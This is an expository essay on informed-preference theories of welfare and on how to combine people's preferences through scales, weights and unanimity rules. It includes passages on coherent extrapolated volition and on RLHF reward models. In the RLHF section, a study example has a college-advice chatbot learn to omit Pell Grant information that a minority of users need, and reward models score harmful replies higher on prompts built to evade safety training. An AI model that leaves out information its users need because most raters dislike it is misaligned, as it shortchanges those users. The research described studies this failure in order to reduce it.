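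Fumagalli replies to other critics, mostly economists. Robert Sugden and his colleagues object that informed-preference theories assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. Fumagalli answers that economists can work out informed preferences from what people choose, without assuming that people already had a complete ranking in their heads. For example, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Bernheim sets aside choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake about what is on offer. Economists can look for such mistakes by asking people factual questions to check that they understood the choice, or by tracking their eyes to see whether they looked at all the options.

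Some evidence also suggests that people accept this kind of correction. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people with circular preferences were willing to revise their choices once they noticed the circle. This favours idealisation, since the people themselves endorsed the improvement.

But informed preferences often give a range instead of one answer. Suppose one buyer made the average offers from Hsee's experiment with the music dictionaries. An economist following Fumagalli's approach could report that the larger dictionary is worth $20 to $27 to this buyer and the smaller one $19 to $24, depending on whether the buyer sees one or both. The ranges overlap, so they don't show which dictionary the buyer prefers. Fumagalli regards narrowing the possibilities as enough for many purposes. It would be enough for deciding whether to sell the buyer a dictionary at $15.

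He also lets the amount of information that counts as "informed" vary with the person and the choice. This is reasonable, since choosing a dictionary requires less research than choosing a career, but somebody then has to set the standard. Ana might prefer the doctor's life after reading about the village and the cellist's after spending a wet February there, and both preferences could rest on accurate information. Critics such as McQuillin and Sugden say people can't choose between standards like these without making value judgements of their own. Fumagalli accepts that economists usually have to make some assumptions about what welfare is, but he attributes this to the notion of welfare itself and thinks rival theories face the same difficulty.

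He favors well-informed and consistent preferences mainly because satisfying them tends to leave people better off. This sounds circular if being better off just means having your informed preferences satisfied. His examples are more convincing than the general claim. People who act on false information often miss their own goals, and people with circular preferences can lose money, as Ana did when she traded bets with Ben. In both cases, the person loses by the standard of other things they want, so the examples don't need a separate theory of welfare.

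### Why improve the judge at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raised a challenge that applies even if a fully informed advisor is possible. He compared idealisation to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and charging the battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if a life is good for Ana because she wants it, it is hard to see why anybody should correct her wants first. Correcting them makes more sense if some lives are good for her whether or not she wants them, and her wants are only a way of finding out which.

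Enoch considers other reasons for idealising and finds most of them too weak. Informed desires may fit people's intuitions about what is good for them better than actual desires do, but theorists could rig many different theories to fit those intuitions. David Lewis pointed out that people who are unsure about an option try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there is a value to discover. He concedes that his argument has less force against someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel remarks that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories as proposals of that kind.

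Sobel answers that idealisation uncovers existing facts about what the options are like, and that none of these are facts about value. Someone who wants to find out which flavour of ice cream they like best, for example, should cleanse their palate between flavours, be about equally hungry each time and make sure the first one doesn't taste of toothpaste. These precautions help them taste the ice cream as it is. The person who designs the test doesn't need any idea of which flavour ought to win, and can even run it blind.

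In the same way, Sobel says, the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she falsely imagines and, in a sense, not the one she would actually get. If value comes from wanting things, it is natural to count wants that respond to the thing itself. An informed want also doesn't have to feel like somebody else's. People ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because it might give you desires that weren't really yours.

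This is a good reason to tell Ana what the two lives are like, but not to make her impartial, like Firth's observer. It supports making her calmer or cleverer only as far as that helps her see the options accurately. Sobel grants that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast, and he argued in an earlier article that no judge could have one for every life. Someone comparing ice creams can remove the last flavour with a drink of water, but nothing comparable removes the effects of forty years as a cellist.

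In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his reply to Sobel, Enoch again objects that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count every actual response, and privilege some instead. The woman's longing for the imagined marriage is as real as any other desire, and it may be stronger than any she would have if she knew the truth. Sobel can say that an informed desire fits its object better, but he would still need to explain why, if desire creates value, a better fit should give a desire more power to create it.

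Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends idealisation by comparing value with colour. Tanyi (2026) explains the comparison in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*. People naively think objects have their colours regardless of who is looking, but on the scientific account that Jurjako accepts, colours depend on how perceivers respond. This discovery only slightly changed how people think about colour. They can still say that a coat looks black under a street lamp but is really blue, because some conditions are better than others for seeing colours. So a property can depend on people's responses even though some of those responses are misleading. Jurjako thinks reasons for action could work the same way.

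Tanyi doubts that people could revise their idea of reasons so easily. They were never deeply committed to colours being independent of perceivers, but they care a great deal about whether moral reasons bind everyone, regardless of what anyone feels. He also points out that scientists can fairly easily specify the normal conditions for seeing colours. Jurjako's theory instead depends on what people would do if they were rational, and philosophers disagree about what rationality is.

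Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replies that he means rationality in a thin sense, close to choosing suitable means to one's ends. He doesn't assume that it would lead everyone to the same judgements, and he deliberately leaves room for people to refine it through experience and discussion. The comparison with colour therefore answers Enoch on one point, since it makes sense to prefer some conditions to others even if value depends on the judge, but it doesn't establish which conditions to prefer. Reitsma, in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that the puzzle which led Jurjako to idealise has a simpler solution than idealising.

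### Extrapolating what people want

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed idealising humanity as a whole. He wanted a goal for a very powerful AI, and he didn't want its designers to write down their own values, which might be mistaken. He suggested that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act on the wishes they would then share. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. It resembles Railton's theory with an advisor for everyone, except that an AI has to predict the advice and carry it out.

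When Yudkowsky was writing about ethics in 2008, a reader called Marcello objected that there is no particular reason to expect the extrapolation to be coherent. A person's mood on hearing an argument could influence whether they trusted it. Suppose Ana hears an argument for equality on a good day and accepts it. She then judges each later argument partly by whether it fits with those she has already accepted. If she had heard the first argument on a bad day, she might have rejected it and ended up with quite different values. Philosophers call a process path-dependent if its result depends on the route as well as the starting point.

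The experiments described earlier give this objection some support, though more for the effects of order than for those of mood. The effect of order on philosophers' general principles matters most, because people use their principles to judge later arguments. Nobody has tested whether these differences grow or fade over years of careful thought.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and do nothing where they don't. Critics reply that there may be very little agreement, because people who started with different experiences could end up with very different wishes. Defenders think this exaggerates the problem. Even people who deny that they have consistent values would object if someone emptied their bank account, and it would be odd if learning more made them stop caring about everything. Both sides are guessing about how much agreement there would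 be. The rule is still definite about questions without an agreed answer, since the AI would leave them alone.

A second reply is that the results could differ and still be good. One participant in these discussions imagined a thousand copies of one thoughtful person living together in comfort for as long as they liked, and debating what the AI should do until a large majority supported a plan. Slightly different copies might choose a very different plan. The participant would still be content with a random plan from among those that honestly run procedures of this kind would produce, because they expected nearly all of them to be good.

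This is a reasonable attitude for someone who wants a good future and doesn't mind which one. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the cellist's life is better than the doctor's, if half the procedures would favour the cellist and half the doctor. The reply also relies on a judgement that the procedures are good, which people have to make with the values they have now, before any extrapolation.

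Another suggestion is to improve people only moderately. Its proposer expects that people who were twice as intelligent and had ten times as long to think would mostly move in a consistent direction from where they are now. With unlimited improvement, there might be no single destination. The proposer compares this to a valley that looks smooth from far away but has many separate hollows in its floor. Moderate improvement would get people into the valley, but the choice of hollow would be largely arbitrary. Someone would still have to decide how much improvement is moderate and which abilities to improve first, since a cleverer Ana and a more sympathetic Ana might trust different arguments.

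## Combining several people: scales and weights

Ana and Ben may still like different music when both are rested and fully informed. A group that wants to count both of them can use a weighted total:

V(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's number for option x. Economists call this number a utility. The weight wᵢ is how much that person counts, and Σ means adding over everyone in the group. To use the formula, the group has to decide whom to include, how to put their numbers on a common scale and how much weight to give each person. It may also wonder why it should add the numbers instead of combining them another way.

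### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a few modest-looking assumptions require a group's ranking to be based on adding up its members' utilities. Greaves states these assumptions, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, for a group with fixed membership. Each member ranks all the options, and all gambles among them, without gaps or circles, and values a gamble at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. The group's ranking has the same form. If every member thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, the group ranks it at least as high, and if some member also thinks it is better, the group ranks it higher. Any group ranking that meets these conditions orders gambles by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with a positive weight for each member.

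To see why, suppose Ana's favourite recording is worth 1 to her and 0 to Ben, Ben's favourite is worth 1 to him and 0 to her, and a compromise is worth 0.5 to each. Ana is indifferent between the compromise and a coin toss between the two favourites, since the toss gives her an even chance of 1 or 0. Ben is indifferent too, so the group must be. The group values the toss at the average of the two favourites, so it must value the compromise at that average too. It can't add a bonus because the compromise pleases both people. Ruling out every such bonus or penalty leaves only a weighted sum.

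Egalitarians object to this step. If equality matters in itself, the compromise is better than a toss that is certain to leave one person with nothing. Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. Even if the group ranks the two favourites equally, tossing a coin seems fairer than playing Ana's favourite. But a group that values a gamble at the average of its prizes can't prefer the toss. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont doubted that the group should always follow a unanimous preference between gambles, because people are authorities on their own tastes but not on the facts. Everyone might favour a gamble only because they are wrong about the odds.

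*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the theorem still holds approximately if the group sometimes ranks an option slightly above one that everybody prefers. The group's ranking is then still close to a weighted sum.

But the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and without them the group's ranking is largely undetermined. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) includes a proof that if people's preferences differ enough and weights can be negative, every consistent ranking matches some weighted combination of their utilities. Requiring positive weights rules out only rankings that go against a unanimous preference. The paper also gives extra conditions under which the weights must be equal.

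The theorem does not supply a common scale either. We can multiply all of Ana's numbers by two, or add five to each, and still describe the same preferences. Adding five doesn't change the group's ranking, because it raises every option's total equally. Doubling her numbers can change the ranking, because it has the same effect as doubling her weight (w × 2u = 2w × u). "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the group has chosen a scale. Greaves notes that Harsanyi's result can even be written without weights, if we first multiply each person's numbers by their weight.

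Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that numbers derived from gambles may not measure how well off someone is, even when only one person is involved. Suppose the gamble method puts recording B a tenth of the way from D to A on Ana's scale. B might really be a third of the way up, and the method might place it lower only because Ana enjoys taking risks. Greaves replies that before economists developed the gamble method, phrases like "a third of the way up" probably had no exact meaning, so Harsanyi was free to give them one. His definition makes the claim definite, but anyone who thinks they already understood the phrase will say that he gave it a different meaning.

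### Two scales, two winners

Suppose Ana and Ben rate four recordings, and the gaps between their ratings match the gaps the gamble method would give.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

One common scale sets the gap between each person's best and worst options to 1. Both gaps are 10, so Ana's numbers become 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 1, 1 and 0. With equal weights, B beats A by 1.1 to 1.0.

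Another scale divides each person's ratings by their standard deviation. Ana's four ratings average 2.75 and differ from that average by 7.25, −1.75, −2.75 and −2.75. The squares of these differences average about 17.69, so her standard deviation is about 4.21. Each of Ben's ratings is 5 away from his average, so his standard deviation is 5. A now scores 10/4.21, or about 2.38, and B scores 1/4.21 + 10/5, or about 2.24. A wins, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind.

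The group could have got the same result by keeping the first scale and changing the weights. If Ana has a weight of w and Ben has a weight of 1 − w, A scores w and B scores 0.1w + (1 − w), which is 1 − 0.9w. A wins if w is greater than 1 − 0.9w, so w must be more than 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Using standard deviations amounts to giving Ana a weight of about 0.54, just enough for A to win.

C can't win with any positive weights, because Ben likes B and C equally and Ana prefers B. D can't win either, so a group that disagrees about the weights still knows the choice is between A and B.

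### Giving everyone an equal say

The first of these scales uses the range, the gap between a person's best and worst options. It is simple, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that it is the only way to compare people if utility just represents strength of preference. Sen thought other rules were equally fair, such as setting each person's worst option to 0 and making their utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several rules of this kind. Applied to Ana and Ben, five of them give these results:

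| What the rule makes equal | Ana's ratings divided by | Ben's ratings divided by | Score of A | Score of B | Equivalent weight for Ana on the range scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 4.21 | 5 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 0.54 |
| Average gap between two options | 5.17 | 6.67 | 1.94 | 1.69 | 0.56 |
| Best minus average | 7.25 | 5 | 1.38 | 2.14 | 0.41 |
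| Average minus worst | 2.75 | 5 | 3.64 | 2.36 | 0.65 |

Sen's rule gives the last row when everyone rates the same number of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the last two rules because they give unequal influence to people with mirror-image preferences. A person who loves one option and is lukewarm about the rest should have as much influence as one who hates one option and is lukewarm about the rest, but each rule favours one of them.

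They object that the range scale ignores everything between the extremes. They mostly discuss people who are unsure which moral theory is true, a problem with the same mathematics. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The range scale treats the lie under the second theory as equal in badness to ten billion lives of agony under the first, so she must tell the truth. On a committee, the same scale would give too much power to a member who rates every proposal either "fine" or "unacceptable", at the expense of colleagues who see many grades in between.

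One argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that someone who rates everything the same has no influence on the result, so we could measure a person's influence by how far their ratings are from being all the same. The closest set of identical ratings to Ana's is 2.75 for everything. If we treat the four ratings as coordinates, Ana's are about 8.4 away from that point, and Ben's are 10 away from his closest set of identical ratings. Rescaling their ratings to make these distances equal gives the same result as dividing by the standard deviation.

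This argument depends on how we measure distance. If we take only the largest single difference, we get the range again, and if we add up the differences, we get another rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore offer a second argument, based on voting. They look for the scale on which a little extra weight would be worth the same to everybody, by each person's own standards, before anyone knows what the others want. This again leads to the standard deviation, which they tentatively recommend. One of their collaborators is less satisfied, and concedes in an online post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

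*Intertheoretic utility comparison* also notes two weaknesses of all rules of this kind that respect unanimous preferences and don't simply obey one person. The results can depend on irrelevant options, and people can gain by lying. For example, adding an exact copy of A, which Ana rates 10 and Ben rates 0, changes the standard deviations to about 4.75 and 4.90, and B now beats A by 2.25 to 2.11. Copies don't affect the range, but extreme options do. If the added recording is instead one that Ana rates 0 and Ben rates −10, Ben's range doubles and A wins by 1.0 to 0.6.

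Ben could also cheat on the original list by pretending to dislike C as much as A and D. This lowers his standard deviation to about 4.33, and B wins by 2.55 to 2.38.

The group could avoid some of these problems by setting each person's scale once, using all the options they might ever face. If it sets a new scale for each decision, every decision counts equally for everyone. Suppose Ana slightly prefers satay to pizza and Ben has a peanut allergy. If their scales use the range of that menu alone, each person's favourite scores 1 and the other dish scores 0, so Ana's slight preference counts as much as Ben's allergy. Setting a new scale each time can also make the group's choices go in a circle. Suppose three people each have one of the rankings from Ana's three moods. When the group compares two options at a time, each person's favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the group goes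 round the same circle, by 2 to 1 each time. A permanent scale prevents this, but nobody knows how Ana would rate everything she might ever be offered. If the scale uses the standard deviation, somebody also has to decide how often to count each kind of option, because adding copies of an option can change the standard deviation.

### Measuring who cares more

A scale that gives everyone an equal say doesn't necessarily show who cares more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the "utility monster", an imaginary person whose preferences are so strong that they would decide everything if the group counted them at full strength. A group might think this unfair and give the monster's preferences less weight, while accepting that the monster does care more. A group that wants to give the most to whoever would benefit most needs a scale that compares how much each person would benefit.

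Some sceptics deny that such a scale is possible. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, lists among their worries that nobody can get into another person's mind, and that everything we know about an individual fits many different numbers. Coakley himself thinks such a scale is possible and that the difficulty is one of knowledge. People make interpersonal comparisons all the time. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) gives the example of Donald, who donates $5 to a mosquito-net charity because he is sure that a child at risk of malaria will gain far more than he loses. It would be strange to say that he is neither right nor wrong about this.

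Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which friend would enjoy it most. To answer, he has to compare differences in utility, meaning how much each friend would gain. Adding up utilities requires comparing only these differences, not levels, such as whether one friend is happier than another to begin with.

One way to compare differences is to use a shared anchor. The group picks two situations whose difference it expects to matter equally to everyone, and measures all other differences against that one. Money is a familiar anchor. If Ana would pay $50 to hear A instead of D, and Ben would pay $200 to hear B, the group could count Ben's preference as four times as strong. But Ben may just be richer. Greaves and Lederman criticise economists who avoid openly comparing people but in effect treat an extra dollar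 as worth the same to everyone, rich or poor.

Survey scales use words as anchors, such as "completely satisfied" for 10. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* describes a disagreement about whether people's ratings measure amounts or only rank things. Economists tend to be sceptical that ratings measure amounts, and psychologists less so. Even if ratings do measure amounts, Ana's "completely satisfied" may not be the same as Ben's. An advantage of anchors is that adding a copy of A to the list doesn't change anyone's scale. But the group would already need a way to compare Ana and Ben to check that an anchor matters equally to both.

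Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, follows the economist Francis Edgeworth in measuring strength of feeling in units of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Suppose Ana could notice 30 steps of increasing pleasure between D and A, and three between D and B, while Ben could notice 12 between D and B. A then wins by 30 to 15. This scale measures something in people's experience, and it doesn't depend on how rich they are or which other recordings are on the list. But it assumes that a barely noticeable step is worth the same to everybody. Ana might be better at noticing small changes in how she feels, and her 30 steps might add up to no more pleasure than Ben's 12.

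Harsanyi thought sceptics exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, but he saw a real problem with art. He imagined meeting admirers of very esoteric abstract art that did nothing for him, however hard he tried to understand it. He might have no way to tell whether they truly enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. He was reassured that few moral and political decisions depend on such cases, but that does little to help a group trying to settle which melody is better.

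### Preferring to be someone else

Another approach is to ask people whom they would rather be. Carla might consider whether she would rather be Ana, listening to A with Ana's taste, or Ben, listening to B with Ben's taste. Philosophers call such preferences extended preferences.

Carla's extended preferences would provide a common scale. Suppose she thinks that being Ana listening to D is exactly as good as being Ben listening to D. She is also indifferent between being Ben listening to B and a gamble with an 80% chance of being Ana listening to A and a 20% chance of being Ana listening to D. Then Ben's gain from B is 0.8 times Ana's gain from A. B is worth 0.1 to Ana by her own preferences, so A beats B in total by 1.0 to 0.9.

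Greaves and Lederman argue that Carla can coherently prefer being Ben, even though nobody else could be Ben. They use David Lewis's example of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume and still be wrong about which person he himself is. If people can have beliefs about which person they are, they can have preferences about it too. Carla can prefer being Ben while knowing she never will be, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing there is no cure.

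The more serious problem is that Carla's friends may have different extended preferences. Harsanyi believed this couldn't happen if the descriptions were complete enough. In his account, the utility someone gets from a situation depends on their circumstances and on personal characteristics that come from their genes, education and experience. He thought the same psychological laws governed this relationship for everyone. People know little about these laws, so they make mistakes when they compare other people's utilities, especially across cultures, but Harsanyi thought the comparisons still had meaning.

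Greaves and Lederman reject this argument, using an example from John Broome. Olga values understanding more than money and would rather be an academic than a banker. Neil has the opposite preference. The example then adds to each life the matching values and the upbringing that produced them. Olga still prefers the life of an academic who was brought up to value academic work, and Neil still prefers the life of a banker who was brought up to value money. Knowing what caused their preferences doesn't make the preferences go away. Psychological laws might predict how satisfied an academic or a banker would feel, but a scale based on those predictions would measure feelings instead of preferences.

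So the group would have to combine everyone's extended preferences, which again raises the question of scales and weights. Greaves and Lederman argue that even a good method of combining them wouldn't save the approach. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather hold them as a frustrated academic than as a banker. If her view counts, the theory might imply that Neil would be better off in a job he doesn't want, which contradicts the idea that his own preferences determine what is good for him.

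The theory could instead say that one life is better than another only if no rational, informed person prefers the second. But then hardly any two people's lives would be comparable. If even one such person thought education was bad for people, an extra year of school could not make one life better than another. The remaining option is to insist that all fully rational people have the same extended preferences, because their preferences match the facts about who is better off. But those facts were supposed to come from people's preferences, so nothing would be left to determine either. Greaves and Lederman conclude that people who base well-being on preferences should look elsewhere for a common scale.

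### Setting the weights

Equal weights seem the obvious choice once there is a common scale. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi didn't think he needed an extra assumption of equality to justify them. He argued that someone choosing impartially should act as if they had an equal chance of being any member of the group. A rational person in that position would pick the option with the highest average utility, which gives everyone the same weight. On the range scale, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.55.

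John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought they would choose whatever was best for the worst-off person. Suppose a fifth recording, E, is worth 0.4 to both Ana and Ben. Harsanyi's rule still picks B, but Rawls's picks E, because the worst-off person gets 0.4 from E and only 0.1 from B. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains, Harsanyi's rule treats people equally before they know who they will be, while Rawls's protects them from severe deprivation afterwards. Critics have asked how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either rule.

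Rawls's rule also requires the group to know whether Ana at 0.4 is as well off as Ben at 0.4, not just how much each would gain. Adding 5 to all of Ana's numbers would not change which option Harsanyi's rule picks, but under Rawls's it would make Ben always the worse off. Neither rule provides a way to find the scale. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben still has to know how Ana's pleasure in A compares with Ben's pleasure in B.

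The group might want to give more weight to people with more at stake. If Ana works in a café that will play the recording all day and Ben only stops in for coffee, it seems right for her to have more influence. If the scale gives everyone an equal say, a larger weight is a sensible way to do this. But if the scale already measures how much each person stands to gain, Ana's numbers already reflect her long hours, and extra weight would count them twice.

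Weighting by competence follows Hume and Mill, who put more trust in people with practice or wide experience. It makes most sense where judges can be wrong about something, such as whether a singer is in tune. It is harder to defend when the question is how much pleasure a recording gives people, because an untrained listener's pleasure is as real as a critic's. The group also has to decide who is competent. If Ana is a musician and Ben isn't, even a weight of 0.6 for her is enough to make A win. And expertise doesn't always make judgements steadier, as the experiments on philosophers showed.

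A group can also give equal weight to communities instead of individuals. Suppose three people share Ana's ratings and one has Ben's. On the range scale, A beats B by 3.0 to 1.3 when individuals have equal weight, but B wins by 1.1 to 1.0 when the two camps do. Weighting by camp protects a minority from always losing, but it gives Ben three times as much influence as each person who disagrees with him. It also gives people a reason to divide into more camps.

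### Who is in the group

Adding a person can have the same effect as changing a weight. On the range scale, B beats A by 1.1 to 1.0 when the group is just Ana and Ben. If Ana's sister, who has the same taste, joins, A wins by 2.0 to 1.2. In general, with a people like Ana and b people like Ben, A scores a and B scores 0.1a + b. Ten people like Ana and nine like Ben produce a tie at 10 each. People like Ana then make up 10/19 of the group, or about 0.53, the same threshold as before.

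Whoever recruits the group can therefore decide the result without changing the weights. A survey that reaches mostly Ana's friends will favour A, even if it counts every answer equally. The choice of members matters less if different samples contain a similar mix of tastes, as the German and American listeners in the singing study seemed to. But the group has to check this, because the formula doesn't guarantee it.

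Future people are harder to include. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed group, but many decisions affect how many people will exist. The option with the highest total utility also has the highest average utility if the number of people is fixed, but not always if the number changes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of halving average well-being to make the population four times as large. This doubles the total, so a rule that maximises the total favours the change, and a rule that maximises the average opposes it. Future people's tastes may also depend on what the group decides now. If the group plays only A for the next thirty years, it may raise a generation that likes A, and counting that generation's preferences in advance would help to justify the decision that produced them.

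Animals can't fill in a survey or compare gambles described in words, so people have to estimate what matters to them. How much animals count then depends largely on the choice of scale. Giving every creature the same range would make a hen's best and worst lives as far apart as a human's. Ng's unit might give the hen a much smaller range, but nobody knows how many steps of pleasure a hen can notice.

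If the scale is uncertain, the choice of unit can also change the answer, as Brian Tomasik illustrated with elephants. Suppose you can help one human being or two elephants, and you think it equally likely that an elephant matters a quarter as much as a human being or exactly as much. If you count the human as 1, the two elephants are worth either 0.5 or 2, which averages 1.25, so you should help the elephants. If you count each elephant as 1, the human is worth either 4 or 1, which averages 2.5, while the two elephants are worth 2. Now you should help the human, though your estimates haven't changed. One reply is that people should use the human unit, because they know their own pain directly and understand an elephant's only by comparison, but this reason doesn't come from the arithmetic.

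### Pooling raters to train a chatbot

People can also combine preferences without noticing that they have chosen a scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, then a standard method for training chatbots. Raters choose the better of two responses, and developers use these choices to give every possible response a single score, then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The scores don't account for who made each choice, or for anything else that affected it but is missing from the data.

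Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against another option. Suppose Ana and Ben compare their four recordings, with ties counting as half a win. Each recording is in six comparisons, three by each person. A wins 3.5 of them and B wins 4.5, so B comes first. For A to win, people like Ana would have to make up more than two-thirds of the raters, compared with about 53% on the range scale. The threshold is higher because a comparison shows that Ana prefers A to B, but not by how much. She would make the same choices if she rated B at 9 instead of 1.

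Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point each if the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it is better on average, by 1.2 points per user, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The ranking learned from comparisons matches average utility in some special cases, such as when the missing information adds the same kind of random variation to every option. But comparisons alone don't contain enough information for any method to always recover the average. The raters also have a reason to lie, as voters often do under the Borda count.

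As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on data from raters who had judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With single scores, the scoring model gave the harmful response a higher score for 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Using the low end of each response's range reduced this to 13% in the best version, with only a small loss of accuracy about which responses were helpful.

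The mathematical result still holds wherever developers fit one score to pooled comparisons. But by 2026, critics such as Kanwal and Tran were also questioning whether to use a snapshot of preferences at all.

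## Counting only what every admissible setting agrees on

A group that uses one state for Ana, one common scale and one set of weights gets a winner, but an equally reasonable setting might have produced a different one. The group could instead keep every setting it has no good reason to reject (the admissible settings) and accept a ranking only if all of them produce it. This is the unanimity rule. Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree is similar.

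### One person in several states

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final journal version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel worked out the rule for one person whose choices conflict. They describe each choice situation by a menu and an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect what the person chooses but has no bearing on which option is better for them, such as the order of a list or a number they have just seen.

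Bernheim and Rangel separate ancillary conditions from features of the options by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A car is red whether Ana picks it or a friend picks it for her, so colour is a feature of the car. "Picked by Ana at noon" is no longer true if the friend picks it, so the time of choosing is an ancillary condition. They count hunger as relevant to welfare, so they would describe an option by what the person gets to eat when hungry and when not. But a state that affects only the choosing can reasonably count as ancillary. If Ana picks music today for a party next Saturday, her tiredness today won't affect how good the music is for her, though her mood at the party will.

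The group then finds out what Ana would choose from every menu in every condition, and removes any choices that are poor guides to what is good for her. For any two options x and y, it looks through the remaining choices for one where she takes y although x is on the menu. If there are none, x is better than y, which Bernheim and Rangel write as x P\* y:

x P\* y if and only if Ana never chooses y from a menu that includes x

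Suppose Ana is choosing between a cello suite, a jazz record and a folk album, and always takes whichever available option she ranks highest at the time.

| Ana's state when she chooses | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Cello | Jazz | Folk |
| Tired | Jazz | Cello | Folk |
| Just home from a concert | Cello | Folk | Jazz |

She never takes folk when she could have cello, so the rule ranks cello above folk. It doesn't rank cello against jazz, because she takes jazz when she is tired and cello otherwise. It doesn't rank jazz against folk either, because she prefers folk after a concert. If all three are on offer, the rule excludes only folk, since nothing ranks above cello or jazz.

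### Why the ranking can't go in a circle

The rule can't rank options in a circle. Suppose it put cello above jazz, jazz above folk, and folk above cello. The rule ranks one option above another only if Ana never takes the lower one when the higher one is available. Each of the three ranks below another, so she could never take any of them from a menu of all three, yet she has to take something. The same argument works for any number of options.

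The argument requires knowing what Ana would take from the full menu. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. If those are the only choices on record, the ranking is circular. But if the person also picks a when all three are available, they have chosen a when they could have had c, so c no longer counts as better than a and the ranking is no longer circular. The result is still a little odd, because the rule ranks a above b and b above c but doesn't rank a and c.

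In 2016, Bernheim proved that P\* is the only relation that meets three requirements. It must contain no cycles, it must put x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and it must not treat any admissible choice as a mistake. The last two requirements leave only P\*, because if the person ever chooses y when x is available, putting x above y would treat that choice as a mistake.

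### Why it may rank almost nothing

One contrary choice is enough to remove a ranking. In the kidney studies, people almost always gave their usual answer about the easy pairs of patients, but the rule would not rank even an easy pair for a participant who slipped once on it. More evidence makes this worse because, as Rubinstein and Salant (2012) point out in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, the relation ranks fewer options as the record of a person's behaviour grows.

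Even so, it may rank enough options for the decision at hand. Bernheim and Rangel show that if a person's choices are close to consistent, the result is close to the ordinary ranking. Bernheim also describes a study of workplace pensions he did with Fradkin and Popov. Many workers stay with whatever contribution their employer sets as the default, as if changing it were an extreme burden, but most explanations of this behaviour imply that the burden would seem very small in other conditions. The choice of which conditions count made surprisingly little difference to the best default, because only workers who change their contribution bear the burden, and for them it is fairly small anyway.

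### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, independently developed a similar model. A is the menu, and f is the "frame", their term for an ancillary condition. Their relation ranks x above y if the person picks x from the menu of just x and y in every frame. It ranks at least as many pairs as Bernheim and Rangel's, because it doesn't use choices from longer menus.

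An example from Bernheim and Rangel shows the difference. A shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. If the shopper would always take strawberry when the only other option was to take nothing, Salant and Rubinstein's relation ranks strawberry above taking nothing. Bernheim and Rangel's relation doesn't rank the two, because the shopper once took nothing when strawberry was available.

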